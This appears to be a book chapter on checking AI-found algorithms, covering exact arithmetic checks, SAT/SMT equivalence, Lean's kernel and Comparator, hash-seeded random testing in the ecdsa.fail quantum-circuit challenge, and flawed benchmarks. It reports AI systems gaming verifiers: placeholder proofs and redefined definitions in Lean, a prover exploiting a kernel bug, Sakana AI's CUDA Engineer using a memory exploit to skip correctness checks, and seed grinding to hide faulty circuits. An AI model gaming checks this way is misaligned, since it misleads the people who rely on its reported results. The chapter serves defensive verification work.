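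$$1\cdot 1\cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot 1\cdot 1 = 0.$$

For 4-by-4 matrices, each table has 16 entries per product, which gives $16^3 = 4{,}096$ equations. AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications must satisfy all of them. Checking this requires adding up fewer than 200,000 terms, so it is nearly instant even though the search was hard. The equations do not rely on $ab = ba$, so the entries can themselves be matrices, and a method for small matrices can multiply large ones block by block.

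Searches usually start from decimal coefficients and adjust them to reduce the total error in the equations. They end with numbers like 0.9999997 where an exact method would have 1. It is tempting to accept anything with a small enough error, but a small error does not show that an exact solution exists nearby. Take a simpler problem, computing both $a_0b_0$ and $a_0b_1 + a_1b_0$. Any exact method of this kind needs three multiplications, but two come as close as anyone likes. Let $p = a_0b_0$ and $q = (a_0+\varepsilon a_1)(b_0+\varepsilon b_1)$. Then

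$$\frac{q-p}{\varepsilon} = a_0b_1 + a_1b_0 + \varepsilon\, a_1b_1.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the error is a thousandth of $a_1b_1$, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ shrinks it further, but at $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula divides by zero. A verifier with any tolerance above zero would therefore accept the formula for a small enough $\varepsilon$, even though no exact two-multiplication method exists. Errors also compound when a program applies the method recursively to blocks.

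Rounding each coefficient to a nearby simple value, such as 0, 1 or −½, allows every equation to be checked exactly in whole numbers or fractions. The rounding can be a guess because the exact check comes after it. A candidate fails if any equation does not hold. Some correct methods fail too, because rounding can miss their exact coefficients.

The reader has to trust only the short derivation of the equations and a few lines of exact arithmetic, which anyone can rewrite independently. The choice of number system is part of the specification, because a method that satisfies the equations only modulo 2 multiplies matrices of bits correctly but ordinary matrices incorrectly.

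### Asking a solver where two circuits differ

Logic circuits with many inputs are too large to check by enumeration, so engineers use a solver to look for an input on which the candidate and a trusted reference circuit disagree. They feed the same inputs to both circuits and join each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. An OR gate combines the results, so the final output is 1 exactly when at least one pair of outputs differs.

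A SAT solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or establishes that there are none. Suppose a search proposes replacing $(a \wedge b) \vee (a \wedge \neg b)$ with plain $a$. The solver receives

$$\big((a \wedge b) \vee (a \wedge \neg b)\big) \oplus a.$$

If $a$ is 0, both circuits give 0. If $a$ is 1, the first reduces to "$b$ or not $b$", so both give 1. No input makes the formula true, so the replacement is correct. We reached this conclusion without choosing a value for $b$. Solvers save time in the same way. They fix a few variables, work out what follows, and when they reach a contradiction, record a rule that excludes every other assignment with the same flaw. An SMT solver also handles arithmetic on whole numbers and machine words, so the formula can contain a 64-bit subtraction directly.

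Mukherjee and Regehr, in *Iago*, apply this to superoptimisation, the search for a better version of a short piece of compiled code. The older tool Souper enumerates possible replacements and tries to verify each one. This takes about 24 hours on 128 processor cores for SQLite, a database program with about 54,000 lines of code. Iago instead asks a language model for a few plausible replacements, and the checker Alive2 uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether they are correct.

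One of Iago's rewrites replaces $31 - x$ with $x \oplus 31$, where $\oplus$ now works bit by bit. For $x = 32$ the two disagree: the XOR gives 63, while the subtraction wraps around to a huge number. But the original instruction carries a flag that promises $x$ will never exceed 31. In that range the subtraction never borrows, because 31 is 11111 in binary, and the results agree. The solver therefore has to look for an $x$ with

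$$x \le 31 \quad\text{and}\quad 31 - x \ne x \oplus 31,$$

and there is none. The new code needs one instruction on a RISC-V processor and two on an x86-64 one, so the same verified rewrite can have a different score on different machines.

Mukherjee and Regehr first returned the solver's counterexamples to the model, and that did "not work, at all". Simply asking again worked somewhat better. This contrasts with the large gains from counterexamples in the regular-expression experiments, perhaps because a string that breaks a pattern is easier to interpret than a pair of 64-bit numbers. What helped was to keep the structure of a wrong answer and discard its constants. The solver then looks for constants $c$ that make the candidate $P_c$ match the target $T$ on every input:

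$$\exists c\ \forall x:\ P_c(x) = T(x).$$

This is again counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, with the solver proposing the constants. Iago found 7.4% fewer optimisations than Souper, but 35.7% of Iago's results were new.

Mukherjee and Regehr call Iago sound but not complete. Every rewrite it outputs has passed the solver, but Iago may miss a better version of the code. The language model may not propose it, or the solver may time out, which a sound system has to treat as a rejection. Passing the solver also doesn't make a rewrite useful. One accepted rewrite replaced a test with the condition $x = y$ in a setting that already assumed $x = y$.

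To trust a solver's verdict, we need the translation from code to formula to be faithful, including details like the flag on the subtraction. We also need the solver to be right when it reports that no input makes the two circuits differ. Many SAT solvers can support that result with a proof that a much smaller program checks. If the solver instead reports a differing input, anyone can confirm it by running both circuits on that input.

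The specification must also come from a source other than the proposer. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) evolves C programs together with formal annotations that state what each function requires and guarantees. Solvers try to prove, within set limits, that the code matches the annotations, and the best version of the system succeeded on 90.36% of problems. However, the language model writes both the code and the annotations. A candidate gets one point for valid syntax and one for a completed proof, so an annotation that guarantees very little would score as well as a faithful one.

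### Lean's kernel and the ways around it

A solver usually settles a question about circuits of one fixed size, so a claim about every size, or about all whole numbers, needs a proof. In Lean, a user writes definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof in a formal language. Programs called tactics fill in routine steps, and a language model may write the whole file. Neither the tactics nor the model has to be reliable, because Lean passes the finished proof to a small program, the kernel, which checks every step against the rules of its logic. If the kernel is correct, a bug in a tactic cannot make Lean accept a false statement as a theorem.

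A Lean file can compile without containing the proof a reader expects. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest mistakes from malicious attempts to mislead, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. It recommends checks against several such problems.

The most common way to leave a Lean proof incomplete is to write `sorry` in place of the missing part, which Lean then assumes as an axiom. Lean's editor can show a theorem as proved even though an earlier result it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom the theorem depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless: one that makes two statements equal if they imply each other, one about grouping equivalent objects, and the axiom of choice.

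An author can also declare the desired result as a new axiom and then cite it. The same command reveals this. It also shows when a proof relies on the result of a compiled program, which is faster but requires trusting Lean's entire compiler as well as the kernel.

Altered definitions are harder to spot, because every step of the proof is valid and the proof uses no unexpected axioms. Suppose the specification requires an algorithm whose `cost` is below 48. A submission that redefines `cost` to be zero for every algorithm can prove this in one line. Lean also lets a file change its own notation, so the theorem can look right even though its meaning has changed. Compiling a Lean file can also run arbitrary code, so a submission might tamper with files that the verifier will later read.

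### Comparing a submission with a frozen specification

Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for these cases. The person who sets the problem writes a trusted "challenge" file, which states the theorem and has a `sorry` in place of the proof. The proposer supplies a separate "solution" file. Comparator then does the following:

1. It compiles the solution in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the code can change, and exports the theorems and proofs in a plain format. It does the same with the challenge.
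2. It compares the two statements, together with every definition on which they depend, directly or indirectly. An altered `cost` fails here.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. This catches both `sorry` and invented axioms.
4. It replays the exported proof through the kernel, outside the proposer's workspace. Users can add a second, independently written kernel.

Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly, since an attacker could craft one that corrupts the program reading it. Its guarantee does not hold if someone has already compiled the submission on the same machine without a sandbox, because the challenge file may have been changed.

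In a plain theorem-proving task, the challenge fixes every definition, but in a search for algorithms, the proposer must supply the algorithm, which is itself a definition. Comparator can check that this definition has the right name and type, but not that it is the kind of answer the problem-setter wanted. The Lean documentation gives the example of a challenge to supply a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A submission can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove in one step that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires another verifier, possibly a person, for every challenge with an open definition. One way to close part of this gap is to require an explicit answer. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) accept a program only if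 its proved resource use also reduces to the claimed formula.

The problem-setter can also forget to tie the cost to the algorithm. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quantum SWAP gate, which exchanges two qubits and can be built from three CNOT gates. An AI agent might prove that some circuit performs the swap, then present a proof that $3 = 1 + 1 + 1$ as proof of the gate count. Both proofs are valid, but the second is not about the circuit. The paper's framework instead derives correctness and cost from a single execution of the same program, so a count for another circuit cannot satisfy the theorem.

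Proof checking also limits how much a person has to read. For a quantum attack on P-256, a widely used encryption standard, the supporting code runs to 309,481 lines. A reviewer who already trusts the shared framework needs to read about 280 of them (0.09%), and a reviewer who doesn't trust it needs to read about 4,400. Those lines contain the problem statement and the definitions behind it, and they may be the most difficult ones.

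### What remains to be trusted

A proof checked in Lean is only as reliable as the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. The proof, produced with AI assistance, was wrong, but it contained no `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) and the kernel accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to a missing check in how the kernel handles certain self-referring data types. Anyone who exploited the bug could prove a contradiction, and hence any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

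The false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel, through an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the original bug because its developers had ported that part from the official kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the proof needed two separate bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Both points are fair. A second kernel gives its full protection only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Lean4lean's were not, and independence may also fail when the proposer can read public bug reports. Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

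Lean has since gained a stronger defence. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) presents con-leche, a kernel with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof, which the official kernel checked, assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. It does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so to guard against compiler errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language with a different compiler. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall that Lean's rules are consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a common extra assumption, is too, and very few mathematicians would doubt that it is.

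It is less clear how likely an AI system is to exploit a bug in practice. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent try to exploit Lean bugs unless explicitly told to. But a model trained on the verifier's verdicts can learn to exploit a bug without deliberately looking for one, because training reinforces whatever passes. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on a bug in an older version of Lean. Because of the bug, a search command reported success although the theorem had never passed the kernel in the normal way.

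The specification is a much larger source of error than the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, but that count covers 13 overlapping versions of the benchmarks, and most of the findings are warnings about risky patterns. Only 398 come with a machine-checked demonstration of a defect, and 199 of those are improper axioms in one version of one benchmark.

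Many of the warnings concern arithmetic. Lean gives every division and subtraction a value: $2/0$ is 0 and, for natural numbers, $2 - 3$ is also 0. So the statement that $(n-1)+1 = n$ for every natural number $n$ is false in Lean, because the left side is 1 when $n = 0$. Other errors weaken a problem. For example, one formal statement kept an inequality but dropped the question of when the two sides are equal.

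These mistakes can make a prover look less or more capable than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems whose formal versions were unprovable. Two provers solved none of them, but after corrections one solved three and the other solved two. When a formal version is weaker than the original, a prover can succeed without solving the intended problem. The formal version of one of Paul Erdős's problems was weaker than he had intended, and nobody noticed until a system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of it. In a search for new results, a weakened statement is more dangerous than an unprovable one because a proof of it looks like a discovery.

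Language models can help find such errors but do not yet replace a human reader. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the problems it flagged actually had errors. Newer models may do better. The safest specification is one that specialists wrote and examined before the search began. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched the proved theorem to a statement already in Lean's shared library. Most AI-generated proofs have had less scrutiny. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on that code.

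A valid formal proof of a correctly stated theorem does not show that an accompanying proof in ordinary language is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$, based on the incorrect factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof using the right factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, which verified the claim but not the argument they had submitted. A system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it has an incentive to repair or replace the original argument.

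They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Lemma 8.6 of the written paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order $m$ using derivatives of another function up to order $m+4$. The corresponding Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order $m+5$, so it is weaker. A later bound on the pressure also differs between the paper and the Lean version, in both its formula and its proof method.

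Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so a specialist can still check a single definition. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof shows the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to build on the paper, because anyone who cites Lemma 8.6 with order $m+4$ is using a bound that the Lean proof does not establish.

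## Randomised testing and the elliptic-curve circuit challenge

Exact methods need either a small number of inputs or a proof for each candidate. When a circuit has too many inputs to try and a search produces thousands of versions, testing each version on a random sample of inputs takes less work. If a version passes on every sampled input, the test puts an upper limit on the share of all inputs on which it fails. This does not show that the circuit is correct everywhere, but the limit is enough for some applications.

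The 2026 public competition ecdsa.fail relied on this kind of testing. More than 100 people and their AI coding agents worked on a quantum circuit that adds two points on an elliptic curve, the most computationally demanding part of a possible future attack on Bitcoin's signatures. The curve has about $2^{256}$ points, so nobody can test the circuit on all of them.

### Quantum circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate

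A register of $n$ qubits can be in a superposition of all $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, with a complex number called an amplitude for each string. To check an arbitrary quantum circuit, an ordinary computer has to keep track of all these amplitudes. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit for such checks at roughly 40 qubits, but point-addition circuits use about a thousand.

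Khattar and colleagues, who work at Google Quantum AI, get around the limit by restricting the operations. A *kickmix* circuit contains only three kinds of quantum operation:

- Reversible logic gates turn one string of bits into another. The most important is the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two others are both 1. It is expensive on error-corrected quantum computers, so designers usually count Toffoli gates as a circuit's cost.
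- Phase gates leave the bits alone and multiply the amplitude by a number such as −1.
- Measurements and resets clear temporary qubits.

If the input is a single string of bits, the state remains a single string throughout. The simulator therefore stores only one bit per qubit and one overall phase, and its running time is proportional to the number of gates. On one processor core, Google's software ran a circuit of 86 million gates 102,400 times in 150 seconds.

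The measurements need some explanation. Suppose a circuit has stored $x_1 \wedge x_2$ in a temporary qubit and no longer needs it. It cannot simply discard the qubit, because a leftover value stays entangled with the rest of the computation and destroys the interference on which the quantum algorithm depends. Running the calculation backwards would clear the qubit at the price of another Toffoli gate. A kickmix circuit can instead measure the qubit in a way that returns a random bit $b$, sets the qubit to 0, and multiplies the amplitude by

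$$(-1)^{\,b\,(x_1 \wedge x_2)}.$$

If $b = 0$, nothing has changed. If $b = 1$, the circuit restores the sign by applying a low-overhead phase gate to $x_1$ and $x_2$.

The simulator picks $b$ at random, as nature would. If a circuit omits the correction, the sign comes out wrong on half of the runs in which the temporary qubit held a 1. On each run, the verifier checks three conditions:

1. The input and output registers hold the expected bits.
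2. Every temporary qubit is back at 0.
3. The phase is correct.

An ordinary output test would check only the first condition. A circuit that fails either of the other two can give the right answer on every string and still be useless inside a quantum algorithm.

When the inputs are few enough, the same simulator can test every one. Khattar and colleagues do this for a circuit that computes inverse square roots, which has 3,133,452 possible inputs. They run the circuit 64 times on each input to cover different measurement outcomes, about 200 million runs in all.

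### What a clean sample certifies

Suppose a circuit fails on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The chance that it passes $N$ independent random tests is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To find the largest failure rate that could plausibly go unnoticed, choose a small probability $\delta$ and solve

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N = \delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \varepsilon = 1 - \delta^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

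Khattar and colleagues use $\delta = 2^{-128}$, for which $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 88.7. With $N = 10{,}240$ tests, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.87%. A circuit that fails on 1% of inputs or more therefore has a chance below $2^{-128}$ of passing every test. Ten times as many tests lower $\varepsilon$ to 0.087%. The formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so a sample of this size works as well for $2^{256}$ inputs as for a million.

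The verifier tests one string at a time, but the quantum algorithm will run the circuit on a superposition,

$$\sum_x \alpha_x |x\rangle, \qquad \sum_x |\alpha_x|^2 = 1.$$

The circuit acts on each string separately, so it produces the right result except on the part of the state made up of failing inputs. If those inputs have total weight $\varepsilon$, that part is a vector of length $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, because weights are squares of amplitudes. The circuit turns it into another vector of the same length, at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ away from the correct one. Khattar and colleagues show that this changes the probability of any later measurement result by at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The argument also requires the circuit to send different inputs to different outputs, as it does when it clears temporary qubits properly.

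Because the guarantee depends on the square root of the failure rate, it is much weaker than one might expect from the rate alone. A failure rate of 1% allows the probability of a result to change by up to 0.2, and a rate of 0.1% allows it to change by up to 0.063.

The argument also assumes that the verifier draws each test input $x$ with probability $|\alpha_x|^2$, its weight in the real algorithm. A circuit that fails only on numbers below a million would almost certainly pass tests on random 256-bit numbers, but it would be useless in an algorithm that mostly uses numbers in that small range. For a circuit that decodes error-correcting codes, Khattar and colleagues therefore calculate how often each number of errors occurs in the algorithm and draw test inputs with the same frequencies.

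### Deriving the tests from the submission

Google's verifier computes a hash of the submitted circuit file and uses it to generate the test inputs. The hash is a short string of bits that changes unpredictably if even one byte of the file changes. The proposer therefore cannot know the tests before finishing the circuit, whereas a fixed, public list would let them tailor the circuit to it. Anyone with the file can also reproduce the tests, which outsiders could not do if the list were secret.

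However, the proposer can finish a circuit, see which tests it gets, and try again with a trivially different file. For example, applying the same NOT gate twice changes the hash but not what the circuit does. Each edit produces a new random sample of tests, so repeated edits will eventually produce a sample that misses all of a faulty circuit's faults. This is known as seed grinding. The table shows how many edits it takes on average to pass 9,024 tests, the number that ecdsa.fail used.

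| Share of inputs on which the circuit fails | Average number of tries for a clean pass |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 8,300 |
| 0.2% | 70 million |
| 0.5% | $4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 1% | $2 \times 10^{39}$ |

A computer can easily try 8,300 versions, and a determined participant can try 70 million, but nobody can try $10^{39}$. This is why $\delta$ has to be so small. Most statistics accept a 5% risk of error, but a proposer who can repeat the test at will would get past that in about 20 tries. With $\delta = 2^{-128}$, the 1% limit holds even against enormous amounts of grinding. A clean pass is therefore strong evidence that a circuit fails on less than 1% of inputs, but very weak evidence that it fails on less than 0.1% if the proposer was free to grind.

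Khattar and colleagues close most of this gap in a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. They announced it in October 2026 with $150,000 in prizes. Their verifier adds a secret value, called a salt, to the hash. Participants therefore cannot work out their tests on their own computers and must make a submission for each new sample. Outsiders can still repeat the check once the organisers publish the salt.

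The decoding task also penalises failures instead of forbidding them. The score includes the number of extra runs that the algorithm would need if the circuit failed at the highest rate the tests cannot rule out. Even a perfect circuit, which passes all 102,400 tests, receives a 19% penalty, because the tests cannot distinguish it from one that fails on 0.087% of inputs.

### Google's withheld circuits

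The challenge grew out of two circuits that Google researchers and colleagues at other institutions announced in March 2026 but kept secret. The circuits add points on secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use for signatures. Such additions make up most of the computation in Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for working out a private key from a public one. With Google's circuits, the attack would need considerably fewer resources than earlier published estimates had suggested.

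In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls finding the improvement a year earlier and meeting resistance to publishing it, because the details might help attackers more than defenders. As a compromise, the team published a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic certificate that a program produced a stated result on a secret input. Here the program was the simulator, the secret input was the circuit, and the result was that the circuit had passed 9,024 tests within stated limits on qubits and gates.

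Two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits published its own certificate. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that flaws in Google's checking program allowed the firm to certify a false resource count. The certificate was for a point addition with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, but the circuit behind it contained almost six million Toffoli gates. Google's original software accepted the certificate.

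The errors were in the program, not in the mathematics of sampling or the cryptography, and they affected both the score and the correctness check. The cryptography correctly certified what the program had done. Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits states that Google's scientific claims are unaffected. It adds that it could find the flaws only because Google had released the simulator with good documentation.

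Gidney congratulated Keegan Ryan, who found the flaws, and now considers such proofs the wrong way to share this kind of research. Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. The secret lasted about two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in France, combined ideas from Google's earlier papers and published circuits that need similar resources.

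### The ecdsa.fail challenge

On May 30, 2026, two days before Schrottenloher's paper appeared, the blockchain company Eigen Labs opened the ecdsa.fail challenge, with a test program based on Google's. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) tell its history in *ECDSA.Fail*. A circuit's score was the largest number of qubits in use at once multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates executed, and lower was better. Anyone could submit a circuit, and accepted ones became public, so other participants could build on them. According to Khattar and colleagues, most participants had no background in quantum computing.

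The challenge was in effect a verifier-guided search in which many people independently proposed candidates and the candidates were public. Participants ran agents for long periods, gave different agents different ideas to test, and recorded failures so that later agents would not repeat them. By July 26 the service had received 826 submissions and accepted 412.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Product |
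|---|---|---|---|
| Starting circuit of the challenge | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 3.17 billion |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 2.99 billion |
| Schrottenloher, arithmetic only | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 2.85 billion |
| Challenge leader, July 26 | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| Later entry with a new division method | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |
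| Challenge leader cited in November | 1,227 | 0.72 million | 0.89 billion |

Google's figures are upper limits. The July leader used about half as many Toffoli gates as Google's low-qubit circuit, with slightly fewer qubits.

However, this comparison overstates the July circuit's advantage, because the challenge set an easier task than the efficient form of Shor's algorithm requires. In the challenge, one of the two points was an ordinary known number, whereas the algorithm looks that point up in a table using quantum data. Long and colleagues adapted the July circuit to do this lookup, which required 11 more qubits and about 30% more Toffoli gates. This raised the product of the qubit and Toffoli counts to 1.96 billion, which is about a third below Google's best rather than half.

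The November leader seems to avoid most of this penalty. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) uses it as the core of a design for a complete attack. The known point enters that circuit in five places, only through non-Toffoli gates, so the design loads the table entry there and leaves the core's Toffoli gates unchanged. The lookups still require extra resources.

A separate track rewarded circuits with few qubits. In July, the lowest known Toffoli gate count for a circuit with fewer than 1,000 qubits was 28.8 million, and a circuit with 825 qubits needed 489 million. Long and colleagues suspected that this steep rise reflected the designs found so far rather than a fundamental limit. Their suspicion gained support by October, when a circuit with 893 qubits stayed within Google's published Toffoli limit (Ivezic, 2026, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*).

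### How much came from approximation

The leading circuits fail on some inputs. Designers can save gates by leaving out parts that matter only in rare cases. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own circuits in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*. In ecdsa.fail, a participant could shorten a calculation by a few bits, accept occasional errors, and then search for a set of tests that missed them. The organisers allowed this, and their format reserved space for 48 pairs of cancelling NOT gates, which gave each circuit about 280 trillion equivalent versions. By the formula above, a participant who searched all of them could hide a failure rate of about 0.37%.

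The July leader passed all 9,024 of its tests but failed on 0.192% of 100,000 fresh inputs. At that failure rate, passing every test takes about 34 million tries on average. If the test inputs had been an ordinary random sample, a perfect record would have given 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.033%. Grinding concealed a rate nearly six times that. The circuit is a false positive if the specification requires a correct answer on every input, but it meets a specification that allows failures on up to 1% of inputs.

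The looser specification is reasonable here. A complete attack uses 28 additions, so the chance that any of them fails is at most about 5.4% if the test inputs are representative of those in a real attack. An attacker can easily check the resulting private key against the public key and run the algorithm again if they don't match. On this estimate, failures increase the expected computation by about 6%, far less than the looser specification saves. Long and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, because nobody has tested a complete attack circuit. They also retested 42 successive leading circuits on 50,000 common inputs. Most of the improvement remained after they adjusted for each circuit's failures, but over a whole attack some of the small gains shrank or became losses.

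It is harder to tell how many gates the approximations saved. Google's and Schrottenloher's circuits are approximate too, though Schrottenloher's fails on at most about one input in 10,000, around a twentieth of the July leader's rate. At least one kind of failure can be reduced with few extra gates. The July circuit carries out its divisions in a fixed number of steps, and it fails on the few inputs that need more. Raising the number of steps from 258 to 261 cut these failures tenfold. This suggests a much more accurate circuit would need only slightly more gates, but Long and colleagues do not report an exact version.

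They also classified 400 accepted changes by their main effect. Of these, 244 (61%) removed gates or bits that seemed unnecessary, most often by making a comparison or an addition narrower. Some of these removals are provably safe, while others fail on a small fraction of inputs. Another 19 changes only found a luckier set of tests. This can improve even a correct circuit's score, because the score counts the average number of Toffoli gates executed, and some of these gates run only under certain conditions. About half of all the changes they examined combined a real modification with a new set of tests. These counts don't measure how much each change improved the score, and the largest gains came from a small number of new designs.

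### How much people already knew

The most important of those designs came from people. To add points $(x_R, y_R)$ and $(x_A, y_A)$, a circuit must first compute the slope of the line through them,

$$\lambda = \frac{y_R - y_A}{x_R - x_A} \pmod p.$$

The division takes by far the most resources. Circuits do this with a version of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly subtracts one number from another to find their greatest common divisor. A quantum circuit must be able to run backwards, so it has to record which branch it takes at each step. The starting circuit kept a large record. Google researchers had published a more compact method in 2025 for a different problem, and Schrottenloher applied it to point addition.

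No participant's agent had made that connection first. Submissions used the compact method only after Schrottenloher's paper appeared, and agents then implemented and refined it quickly. This is weak evidence about what agents can do, since the paper came out when the challenge was two days old and had few participants. But much of the improvement in the score was catching up with published work. By July the score had fallen by 86%, a factor of about 7.2. Matching Schrottenloher's circuit accounts for a factor of about 3.8, and improving on it accounts for a further factor of 1.9.

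Some of that further progress was also close to earlier human designs. Trail of Bits' *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1* describes open circuits that combine Schrottenloher's method with a well-known variant of Euclid's algorithm. One of them used 1,169 qubits and 2.09 million Toffoli gates, fewer of each than either of Google's circuits used. The last phase of the challenge before July 26 started from a reworked version of this design.

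The clearest case of something new came after that date. Earlier circuits compared two large numbers at each step to decide which to subtract from the other, and a reversible comparison of 256-bit numbers takes many gates. The new method looks only at their last two bits. It keeps both numbers odd and replaces them in turn. If they leave the same remainder when divided by 4, the new value is half their sum, and otherwise it is half their difference. For example, starting from 13 and 5:

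$$(13,5)\to(13,9)\to(11,9)\to(11,-1)\to(5,-1)\to(5,-3)\to(1,-3)\to(1,-1).$$

No step changes the greatest common divisor. The record of which steps were sums and which were differences is enough to work out that $1/5$ is 8 modulo 13, which is correct because $5 \times 8 = 40 = 3 \times 13 + 1$. The new circuit used 26% fewer Toffoli gates and 171 more qubits than the circuit it started from, which lowered the score by 15%. The test on the last two bits and the compact record were both already in the literature. Long and colleagues credit the combination of the two to a workflow in which agents did much of the work, and call the result structurally distinct from earlier designs.

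They do not claim that agents caused the whole improvement. People chose the goals, redirected stalled searches and supplied some of the main ideas, while agents did most of the implementation and testing. There was no comparison group without agents, and the public record omits an unknown number of private failures. The verifier could establish that a circuit passed its tests with a given resource count, regardless of who or what had designed it.

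## When verifiers accepted wrong or worthless results

The organisers of ecdsa.fail knew that their tests would accept circuits that fail on a small share of inputs, and they could calculate how large that share might be. In most documented verifier failures, though, nobody knew about the defect until a result looked too good. These failures have five kinds of cause: the verifier runs too few tests, lets the candidate influence its own score, uses a numerical approximation that hides errors, measures the wrong resource, or enforces a specification that a useless result can meet. One early case involved nearly all of these defects.

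### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, in which language models write and evolve GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

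Users of the social network X examined the kernels within days. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug in the code. Sakana AI then published a correction, which is reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, and it had also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised a revised paper.

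The benchmark was KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged about 40 of them problematic. Sakana AI's researchers returned to the benchmark seven months later and ran a new version of their system on 200 of the tasks, with an average speedup of 3.13 times (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). When they excluded the defective tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times. More than three quarters of the apparent gain over PyTorch had come from defects in the tasks, and some individual kernels showed false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

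KernelBench tested each task on only one input configuration. Some tasks had outputs so small that rounding error could exceed them. If every correct output is below 0.00001 and the verifier tolerates errors of that size, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. In other tasks, the output hardly changed when the random inputs changed. Some of the PyTorch programs used for comparison were inefficient, which made any competent kernel look fast. For small kernels, the measured time was mostly CPU overhead.

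Lange and colleagues built a replacement, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs and starting states and times each kernel in more than one way. It also tests the backward pass, which neural networks need for training. The best speedups on this benchmark were about 2.5 times, for forward passes. Language-model judges screen the kernels first, with accuracies of 73 to 82% depending on the type of error. Kernels that get through must still pass the tests on real hardware.

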